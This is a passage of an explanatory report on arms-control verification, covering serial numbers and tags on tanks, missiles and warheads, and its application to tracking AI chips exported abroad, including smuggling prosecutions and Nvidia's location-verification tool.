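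The negotiators also sought to detect only large violations. Western experts were inclined to call a violation militarily significant when it exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 percent, or 4,000 to 6,000 tanks for one alliance. Inspectors can find a surplus of that size by counting at a sample of bases. An extra 100 tanks among 20,000 would hardly affect a war, whereas the 100 untagged missiles in Fetter and Garwin's example matter because each could carry nuclear warheads. The threat was also receding. By 1992, according to Lowenthal, US intelligence expected as much as two years' warning of a Soviet attack instead of 14 days.

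The treaty's exceptions would also have complicated a tagging scheme. The limits did not apply to weapons awaiting export, in historical collections or under manufacture, or to those crossing the treaty area within seven days. Many armoured vehicles of the internal security forces were exempt too. An untagged vehicle might therefore have been legal, so the parties would have needed either to tag exempt vehicles as well or to investigate each claim of exemption.

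Negotiators did provide for identifiers in the destruction of surplus weapons. Inspectors could record a tank's factory serial number, or put a special mark on it, before the owner cut it up, and check it again afterwards. Otherwise, an owner could show inspectors an intact tank and then the wreck of a different one. Counting the tanks that remained at the regiments could not establish whether a particular tank was gone. Helicopters converted to exempt versions also had to have a serial number stamped permanently into the airframe, so that inspectors could tell them from those that still counted.

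### The record of the treaty

The first data exchange led to a dispute over about 3,500 weapons that the Soviet Union had transferred to naval infantry and coastal defence units and claimed the treaty did not cover. The United States refused to proceed with ratification until a compromise in June 1991, which let these units keep the weapons but required the Soviet Union to withdraw an equal number from other units. Tags would not have prevented the dispute, because everyone agreed that the weapons existed and disagreed only about whether the treaty covered them.

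Before it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had also moved 57,000 armoured vehicles, guns and other pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the accounting area. This did not break the treaty, but it left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons to destroy. It later agreed to destroy or convert about a quarter of the equipment it had moved.

The Soviet Union also declared fewer objects of verification than expected. A Soviet negotiator had spoken of about 1,600, but the final declaration listed 910. Under a 20 percent quota, this lowered the number of inspections from about 320 to 182, so a country could reduce inspections by declaring fewer units. In December 1991 President Bush reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by underreporting both its weapons and its objects of verification.

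Western intelligence agencies found the discrepancies by comparing the declarations with their own estimates, which were also fallible. According to Lowenthal, the United States had apparently not known that East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy under an earlier treaty.

By the time the treaty took effect in July 1992, the Soviet Union had broken up and its successor states had to divide its allowance among themselves, but the cuts still went ahead. *The Treaty and the Mission*, a history of the American inspections, puts the required reductions at more than 38,500 weapons. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that the parties had destroyed 50,000 by 1995.

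In 1999, NATO and its three new members had 16,540 tanks and were allowed 22,664, according to the Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999). Across all five types of weapons, they had 28 percent fewer than the treaty allowed. A country that far below its limit has little reason to hide tanks, so an exact count mattered less than it had in 1989.

The limits still applied to two alliances, although one had dissolved and some of its former members had joined the other. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty with limits for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections. It formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty. Western governments could still photograph Russian bases from space, but they no longer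 had detailed declarations to check the pictures against or the right to go in and count the equipment.

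## Numbered missiles and tags for warheads

The treaty on tanks relied on declared totals for each base, but the United States and Russia also numbered individual weapons under their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, required a number on every intercontinental missile built for a mobile launcher. New START, which took effect in February 2011, extended the rule to every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Under both treaties each country numbered its own weapons, and anyone could have copied the numbers with paint and a stencil.

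### Why mobile missiles were the hard case

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in a silo stays where it is for decades. Satellites can photograph the silo while crews are digging it, and the number of silos limits how many missiles can be ready to fire from them. Missile submarines take years to build and have to return to port, so satellites can count them too. But a mobile missile travels in a *launch canister*, a closed tube on a heavy truck. Crews can drive the truck from its garage into a forest, where satellites can lose sight of it.

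Counting the trucks would not have been enough, because crews can reload a launcher after it fires. A side with spare missiles could therefore fire more missiles than it had launchers, so START I also capped spare missiles for mobile launchers at 250 for each side. Satellites can't see into the warehouses where spares are kept, and inspectors who visited one warehouse after another could count the same missile twice.

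### The number under START I

The treaty required a *unique identifier* for each of these missiles. The State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines it as a non-repeating production number, or a copy of that number. The party that owned the missile applied the identifier using its own technology.

For missiles that already existed when the two sides signed the treaty, the owner numbered only the canister. For missiles that left the plant later, the owner numbered both the canister and the first stage, the missile's lowest section, and told the other side which stage belonged in which canister. The owner could not change these numbers afterwards. Missiles kept without canisters carried the number on the first stage.

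Inspectors could read the numbers when checking the opening figures and later updates, when visiting new sites, after mobile missiles had returned from a dispersal, and when the owner destroyed a missile. The host's escort chose where the inspectors read from, but the spot had to allow an accurate reading. If a number was out of sight, the host had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface.

In most cases the inspectors saw only the canister. They could read the number on the first stage if it was visible without opening the canister, or if workers took the missile out to destroy it. A mismatch would then have revealed an unreported missile in a reported canister, unless the owner had copied the stage number too. Inspectors could not make this check on the older missiles, which had numbers only on their canisters.

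Each side also had to send the other every mobile missile's number. For a new missile, the owner gave the number to foreign monitors at the plant before the missile left, and then included it in an official notice.

### The factory gate

A missile that left its factory in secret would not have been on the other side's list of numbers. START I therefore allowed American monitors to stay year-round at the gate of the plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that assembled mobile missiles, and to check what came out.

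The gate supplied the receipts for an account in which the whole country was the accounting area:

missiles that should exist = missiles at the start + missiles through the gate − missiles destroyed or fired

A country that starts with 300 missiles, adds 20, destroys 15 and fires 3 in tests has a book inventory of 302. Inspectors could not count all 302 at once because the missiles were spread over many bases. But they had a list of the missiles' numbers, and any missile they found had to be on it. A missile with an unlisted number must have come from a source other than the monitored gate.

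The gate did not cover missiles from a secret plant, or missiles the owner had hidden before the monitors arrived. But it meant that anyone who wanted to cheat needed a secret production line, and a plant for missiles of this size is hard to hide.

Gate monitoring began before START I, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Votkinsk plant had assembled one of the banned types and was still building a longer-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. American monitors were stationed there to check that the banned missile did not leave in the longer-range missile's canister. Soviet monitors had a matching post at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The INF monitoring rights lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. START I gave the Americans a separate right to stay at Votkinsk,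 which lasted until the treaty expired on 5 December 2009.

The Bush administration had agreed to let the monitoring end, and Russia rejected American efforts to restore it in the next treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Russia had reason to object because the burden had become one-sided, since it was still producing mobile missiles and the United States had none in service.

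New START replaced the monitors with a rule that the owner must give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves the plant, so that the other side can watch by satellite. This is weaker than having monitors at the gate, who can also see missiles that the owner doesn't report.

### New START

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A missile counted as deployed when it was in or on its launcher.

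START I, by contrast, had treated almost every launcher as if it contained a missile until the owner destroyed the launcher. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives examples. Empty American silos still counted as deployed launchers after the Air Force had retired their missiles. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Of two missiles side by side in a storage bunker, one might count as deployed and the other not. The treaty also assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The last START I data exchange, in July 2009, therefore counted more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

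| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with numbers | Missiles for mobile launchers | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
| New missiles at the plant | Monitors at the gate | 48 hours' notice |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites to inspect in Russia and other former Soviet states | About 70 | 35 |
| Warheads per missile | Fixed number for each type | Actual number on each missile |

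Ten of the 18 yearly inspections were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at places with only non-deployed ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the lower total did not weaken the treaty, because each Type One inspection combined two kinds of START I visit, making the 18 inspections equal to 28 under START I. The inspections also had half as many sites to cover.

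To count what was actually deployed, each side had to know which missile was where. The owner again applied the numbers, using any method it chose. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this was meant to let each side choose a cost-effective and efficient method. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers.

An inspector cannot read the number on a missile's first stage when the missile is inside a canister or silo, so the owner also had to put the number on the canister, or on or near the launcher. For submarines, the *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013) of the treaty's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, record an understanding that the host may write the number on a sign, attach the sign to a stand or cone, and place it next to the missile's hatch.

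A sign showing a missile's number ties the host to a particular claim, though it is almost useless as physical evidence. Each side had to declare how many warheads each individual missile carried. If the sign gives the number of a missile the host declared with four warheads, and the inspector counts five, the declaration is false.

### One missile from plant to destruction

The two countries used the numbers and notices together throughout a missile's life. For example, if the Votkinsk plant finished a road-mobile missile numbered 204, workers would apply the number to its first stage and its canister. Russia would notify the United States at least 48 hours before the missile left the plant. Once it left, the treaty would apply to it, and the shared database would list it as non-deployed, so it wouldn't count toward the limit of 700.

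A crew at the base loads the missile onto a launcher. Both now count as deployed, and Russia has to report the change. The missile counts as one toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and its warheads count toward the limit of 1,550. On a Type One inspection, Americans can read the missile's number, 204, on the canister, check that the database lists the missile at that base, and count its warheads.

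Some years later the missile needs repair, and the crew takes it off the launcher. Russia has five days to report this. The missile no longer counts toward the 700, but the empty launcher still counts toward the 800. When the missile reaches a repair site, the database should list it there, and inspectors on a Type Two visit can look for it. If Russia has put an unreported missile on the empty launcher, inspectors at the base would find a loaded launcher that the database lists as empty.

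Russia eventually fires the missile in a test or destroys it, and reports that too. Inspectors may check the destruction. Until then, the canister counts as a missile even if it is empty. This rule avoids disputes with inspectors, because an owner gains nothing by claiming that a canister is empty.

### The record and the end of the treaty

Both sides used the system heavily. Each carried out the maximum of 18 inspections in 2011, and by early 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notices, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 328 inspections and 19,852 notices since February 2011, or nearly the full quota of inspections for nine years and about six notices a day.

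The inspections stopped first, when the two governments paused them in 2020 because of COVID-19. The Arms Control Association reported that they extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but that Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own did not have equal access, and then called off a meeting of the joint commission. On 31 January 2023 the State Department declared that this violated the treaty, the first time it had accused Russia of a breach, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

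President Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, though he said it would keep to the central limits. Russia had stopped sending notices by March. In June the United States responded by withholding its own, including those on the locations of missiles and launchers, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). The missiles still carried their numbers, but neither side had a current list to compare them with or the right to go and read them.

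New START expired in February 2026, after Russia had proposed that both sides continue to respect its central limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, told senators that month that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its own deployed force. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

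In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Its source saw no dialogue under way and no point in further Russian proposals. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and, according to China and Russia, reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026). The three also promised to discuss nuclear risks, but Hilotin found no deadline, format or new treaty in the declaration (*'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026).

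### Was a copyable number good enough?

The negotiators accepted plain numbers even though American laboratories worked on high-security identifiers for START from 1986 to 1992, and Fetter and Garwin had published their requirements for tags in 1989. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the numbers, together with notices, inspections and satellites, would reveal any militarily significant violation. One way to test this claim is to ask how a cheater would use a copied number.

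Suppose an owner builds an extra missile and gives it the number 204, which already belongs to a missile at base A. If he puts the copy at base B, an inspector there will see that the database lists 204 at base A. If he keeps both at base A, she will count one missile too many. He could claim that missile 204 had just arrived at base B and that the notice was on its way. But an inspection team that had announced a second visit at the outset could go straight to another site, and the host had to get it there within 24 hours of the team naming the site. If the team chose base A, it would find the other 204.

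The owner's best option is to hide the copy where no inspector goes, and a tag would not reveal it there either. Fetter and Garwin's case for tags was strongest when an inspector found a weapon and did not know where it belonged. New START required the owner to declare a location for every number, so an inspector knew where each missile belonged. A missile found at an undeclared place would be suspicious whatever number it carried.

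The end of gate monitoring made it harder to detect missiles that never enter the system. If satellites detect one in ten unannounced departures from the plant, they have a 65 percent chance of detecting at least one of ten extra missiles and a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one of 30. A small surplus might therefore go undetected. Thirty missiles with four warheads each would add 120 warheads to the permitted 1,550. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and an owner who knew when the satellites passed overhead could lower it.

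Inspections give a second chance to find extra missiles if they end up at a declared site. If inspectors visit 18 of 35 sites each year, chosen at random, they have a 51 percent chance of reaching any particular site in one year and a 76 percent chance over two. They must then find the missile. The treaty helped by restricting movements on the site before the inspection, but the restrictions did not cover roads connecting separate parts of one base.

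The collapse of the treaty also provides some evidence, because it removed the safeguards one after another. Even without inspections or notices from Russia, the State Department concluded in successive reports that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But in its report on 2024, the department thought that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. American intelligence evidently did not need the numbers on the missiles to judge whether Russia had greatly enlarged its force, but it could not determine how many warheads the missiles carried, which only an inspector can count.

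The explanation therefore holds for large violations, but it has never had a hard test. The United States did not accuse Russia of any breach in the treaty's first 12 years, so it did not publicly claim to have found a copied number. Either Russia did not copy any numbers in that time, or it did and nobody noticed.

Plain numbers also had an advantage in the negotiations, because neither side had to let the other attach a device to its nuclear missiles or worry about what the device might contain.

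### Warheads

That worry is greater for the warheads themselves. New START limited only deployed warheads, which inspectors counted on the missile, and neither side had to account for those in storage. A treaty that also covered stored warheads would have to deal with thousands of small objects in bunkers. Their owner may refuse to let anyone attach anything to them, perhaps because it could affect their safety or performance, or reveal where they are and how they move.

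Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a way around this in the early 1990s with its *Buddy Tag*, which does not touch the weapon. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues from Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea with modern electronics in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (2017).

Each country gives the other a Buddy Tag for every warhead the other declares. The country that owns the warheads keeps a tag near each one and sends a tag along whenever it moves a warhead to another site. The tag need not be the same one every time, so the tags do not reveal the history of a particular warhead.

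When inspectors announce a visit, nothing may enter or leave the site. On arrival they check that the tags are genuine, count them, and then count the warheads from a distance. There must be a tag for each warhead. A motion sensor inside each tag shows whether anybody has moved it since the announcement, so the owner can't cover a shortage by bringing in tags from elsewhere.

An owner with 55 warheads, 50 tags and two sites will have fewer tags than warheads at one site or both, however he divides them. An inspector who picks a site at random therefore has at least a 50 percent chance of finding the shortage. With ten sites and a shortage at only one, the chance would be 10 percent per visit. To avoid this risk, the owner would have to keep the extra warheads at an undeclared site with its own guards and workshops.

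### Testing the Buddy Tag

Sandia had expected the 1990s version to be the size of a briefcase. For the new prototype, the Princeton team connected a commercial motion sensor to a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and added batteries that lasted just over a day. A green light meant that the tag had stayed still for the required period, such as 24 or 48 hours, and a red light meant that somebody had moved it. Sandia built a welded aluminium box for the tag, with a small window for the lights. The box needs seals and a tag of its own, because an owner could otherwise open it and disable the sensor, or build a fake. For the box's tag, the team intended to use Sandia's reflective particle tag, which is hard to counterfeit.

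The tag had to give an alarm if anyone moved it more than one metre, and to stay silent if it moved less than 0.75 metres, for example because of machinery nearby. This is difficult because the sensor measures acceleration, and the computer has to work out the distance from it. An error in the acceleration grows with the square of the time:

distance error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

The sensor's smallest step is about two millionths of the acceleration of gravity. A constant error of that size would make an untouched tag appear to have moved 73 km after 24 hours. The team therefore also tried a second method, detecting the pattern of a disturbance in the signal instead of calculating a distance.

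Glaser (2021), in slides also titled *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, reported first tests of this method against industrial background noise. He called for more tests with slower vibrations, and for tests to find the smallest acceleration that the tag could detect. An owner trying to move a tag undetected could in theory take it 10 km in 24 hours with an acceleration of about half a millionth of gravity, which is below the sensor's smallest step, but no truck moves that smoothly.

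One of the three experts who reviewed the design for Sandia asked whether a cheap satellite-navigation receiver would do instead. Its accuracy of about 2.5 metres would be enough, because an owner would have to bring a tag from another site many kilometres away. However, the owner could feed the receiver a false signal. Another reviewer suggested saving power by having the host switch on the tags only when inspectors announce a visit. The host would then need a strict deadline, because a truck travelling at 60 km/h could fetch tags from 30 km away in half an hour.

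The project cost $150,000 and produced a demonstration model, not a finished device. The sensor and the box each cost several thousand dollars, which DeLand and colleagues considered too expensive for a treaty that needed thousands of them. They recommended a trial inspection with several tags and a study of how an adversary might defeat the tags.

Better electronics would not solve the remaining problems. The owner could hide real warheads elsewhere and show the inspectors dummies carrying the genuine tags. Inspectors could reduce this risk by sealing the containers or measuring a few at random, but either would make the inspection more intrusive, which the tag was meant to avoid. Somebody also has to watch the site from the announcement until the inspectors arrive, so that the owner can't drive the surplus warheads away. This is harder with a warhead than with a missile, and the project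 did not work out how to do it.

Critics also asked what the tags add when a declared roster already lets an inspector find a surplus by counting, as with the tanks in Europe. DeLand and colleagues replied that a tag is independent evidence that a warhead belongs to the permitted stock, and that tags would still work if the owner refused to declare how many warheads each site held. The second point is stronger, because a country that will not reveal where its warheads are cannot give inspectors a roster, but Buddy Tags would still let it accept a cap.

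### Tags that report their location

The Buddy Tag sends no signals, but a 2022 proposal from researchers at German and Russian institutes would put an *active tag* on each missile or launcher to report its location by radio. The researchers wanted countries to be able to check limits on missile locations without sending inspectors. The INF Treaty had ended in 2019, and Russia and NATO each feared that the other would place formerly banned missiles within range.

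The owner would choose a place away from sensitive sites where the other side could watch him attach the tag. The tag might then report only whether the missile was inside or outside an agreed area. For Russian missiles the boundary could be the Ural Mountains, so NATO would learn whether a missile was in the European part of Russia, but not its exact location. The tag could also send its data some hours late to make an attack harder to plan. The limited location report and the delay partly answer Fetter and Garwin's objection that a radio beacon on a weapon could guide an enemy's warheads to it.

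The researchers compared three ways for a tag to determine its position. Satellite navigation is accurate to about ten metres but vulnerable to false signals. The tag could instead transmit a signal, and several receivers could locate it to within tens of kilometres, precise enough to tell one side of the Urals from the other. Commercial devices that do this cost a few hundred dollars. The third option is a motion sensor like the Buddy Tag's, which needs no outside signal. With modest equipment it drifts by up to 300 km a day, so the owner would have to reset it regularly at a known point.

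The missile's owner always has access to the tag, so the tag must reveal any attempt to remove it. Otherwise the owner could leave it east of the Urals and drive the missile west. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the owner may switch the tag off, for instance during exercises. Proposals for AI chips to report their location raise similar questions.

An active tag, like any tag, cannot detect missiles that the owner has not declared. The other side would have to find those by satellite or on the ground. The researchers preferred to combine the tags with regular inspections.

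## AI chips sold and shipped abroad

Each missile under New START had one owner, which had to declare its location, but an AI accelerator may be resold several times before anyone switches it on, and its maker may know only the first buyer. Once a chip is abroad, American export officials depend largely on resellers' paperwork, which smugglers falsify.

### From the maker to the data center

Nvidia gives each data center GPU a serial number, which software can read while the GPU is running. The companies that handle the GPU afterwards keep their own records.

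| Company | What it records |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | The GPU's serial number and the server builder that bought it |
| Server builder | Which GPUs are in which server, the server's own serial number, and the customer named on the order |
| Distributor or broker | The servers' serial numbers, or only how many there are, on invoices and packing lists |
| Data center | The servers' serial numbers, and the GPUs' numbers if staff read them with software |

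The two kinds of number can be matched again after delivery. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for the company's servers, explains how a technician can use a faulty GPU's serial number to find its slot.

But nobody routinely compares the lists the way the IAEA matches reports on uranium shipments. A distributor can therefore tell the server builder that a shipment is for one customer and send it to another, and both companies' books will still balance.

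### Two prosecutions

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of restricted servers to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). No court has ruled on the charges.

One order in the indictment was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight GPUs each, which would make 216 chips. The packing list showed a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and the hardware did not need a license to go to Malaysia. Soon afterwards, according to the indictment, one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone on to China.

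The manufacturers had received false papers about the final destination, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors relied on emails and bank records showing that two Malaysian shipping companies had paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. An account of the goods leaving California would not have revealed any wrongdoing.

In the second case, the smugglers also had to deceive an inspector. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server builder, over sales to a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and workers repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late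 April and mid-May 2025 alone.

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to check servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and a colleague had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The deception also targeted Super Micro's auditors, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

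Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

The officer in the warehouse was doing facility accounting. The count would have been right, and the stickers would have matched the invoices, but they were identifiers, not tags. As with spent fuel, inspectors can detect dummies by testing a few items chosen at random. If nine in ten of the servers were dummies, switching on two at random would have had a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one.

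### How many chips reach China

The court cases give dollar values rather than numbers of chips. Lui's order for 27 servers works out at about $35,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. Dividing the other sums by that price gives a rough number of GPUs.

| Alleged sales | Value | GPUs at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Lui, one order | $7.6 million | 216 |
| Lui, all orders | $300 million | About 8,600 |
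| Super Micro case, a few weeks in 2025 | $510 million | About 14,600 |
| Super Micro case, all sales to the Southeast Asian company | $2.5 billion | About 71,000 |

The last two figures are probably too high, since some of the servers contained newer B200 chips, which cost more. At $50,000 per GPU, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000. The company may also have kept some of what it bought. But the table covers only two cases, and there are others. In September, nine people were indicted in Taiwan over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

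Prosecutions therefore show only the minimum amount of smuggling. Estimates of the total also have to allow for undetected smuggling, so their ranges are wide. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If at least half of the $2.5 billion in sales took place in 2024 and the chips went to China, that case alone would exceed the low end of the range. The high end is harder to check because it depends on how much smuggling goes undetected.

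### Measuring distance by delay

A serial number read by software is better than a sticker, but a dishonest operator could alter the software so that it reports any number he likes. Attestation is harder to fake, and an inspector can also use it to check roughly where the chip is:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a *challenge*, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with the secret key inside it and returns the signature.
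3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the maker's record for that chip.

Because the challenge is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, and nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The delay therefore sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually nearer still, because cables take indirect routes and the network equipment and signing add delay.

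Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A chip there can easily reply within 10 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, cannot, because even light in a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip. All of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so one reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there.

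With servers in several places, the inspector can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so he can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, which doesn't help him. A relay, which worried Fetter and Garwin in the case of radio tags, doesn't help him either, because a relay in Kuala Lumpur would still have to wait for the chip in Shenzhen to sign the reply. A chip that is where it should be may look too far away on a slow network, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

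A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could defeat the test, because a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of powerful AI, warns in its *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to extract one for each chip he wants to hide, so the cost of each extraction matters a lot. MIRI recommends better protection against tampering.

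The easier way to avoid the test is not to respond. A chip can't respond if it is in a box or in a Chinese data center with no outside connection. A missing response then has to count as a warning, but many legally held chips won't respond either. If 2 percent of 100,000 chips are awaiting installation, repair or resale at any time, there are 2,000 false alarms to investigate, and 500 smuggled chips could be hidden among them. A deadline for switching on new chips would help, because the servers in the Super Micro case left for China before the warehouse inspection and would have missed the deadline.

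### What Nvidia has built

To use Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, a data center operator installs a program on each server. The program reports the GPUs' identity, health and settings to Nvidia. It also collects measurements of each GPU's internal software, which the GPU signs with a built-in certificate. An Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or fail, as Nvidia explained when it made the tool generally available in May 2026.

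This signed check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The program can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but it can't use the check to confirm that they are genuine. It doesn't support the A100, an even older chip that was also involved in the Lui case.

Nvidia's software estimates a GPU's location from the time that messages take to travel between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The estimate is about as precise as those of ordinary services that guess a user's location from an internet connection. If the GPU does not sign the timed message and the operator's software merely passes it on, a dishonest operator could run the software in one country and keep the GPUs in another.

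The tool was optional at first, and *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, December 2025) pointed out that this limited its value against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the tool. They would use it to prove the identity and location of their GPUs in US government audits. Nvidia also said that it would keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery.

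Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say how an audit would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not announced a penalty for refusing to comply. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but its inventory shows only machines that the operator has enrolled and installed the program on. If a neocloud enrolls 5,000 of its 6,000 GPUs, its report will be accurate for those 5,000 but omit the other 1,000. An inspector can discover the rest only by comparing the report with Nvidia's sales records or counting the GPUs at the site.

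### The law in December 2026

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require chip makers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Support for the bill grew in November 2026, amid allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China.

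The measure was still a bill in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to vote on the package, which it has passed every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so the department could choose tags, accounts or both. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site as one acceptable mechanism. Other options are statements from the companies and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee's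 version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness if the department chooses audits. Suppose 1,000 foreign sites hold American chips and ten have sold theirs to China. If inspectors visit 100 sites at random, they have a 65 percent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. Owners who know the dates in advance have time to borrow chips or build dummies, as the December 2025 inspection showed.

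Other rules govern which chips may be sent where. Malaysia and Singapore did not require licenses for the servers in the Lui case, but since 19 November the Commerce Department has applied its new rule on remote access by Chinese companies to data centers abroad. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its *Entity List* of organizations that need a license to receive American technology, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

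Some sales to China itself have been legal. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since said it stopped selling the H200 there. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defense package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main public objection was that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment on his account. Its announcement of 30 November weakens the objection, at least for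 the simple kind of location check that Fleet Intelligence performs.

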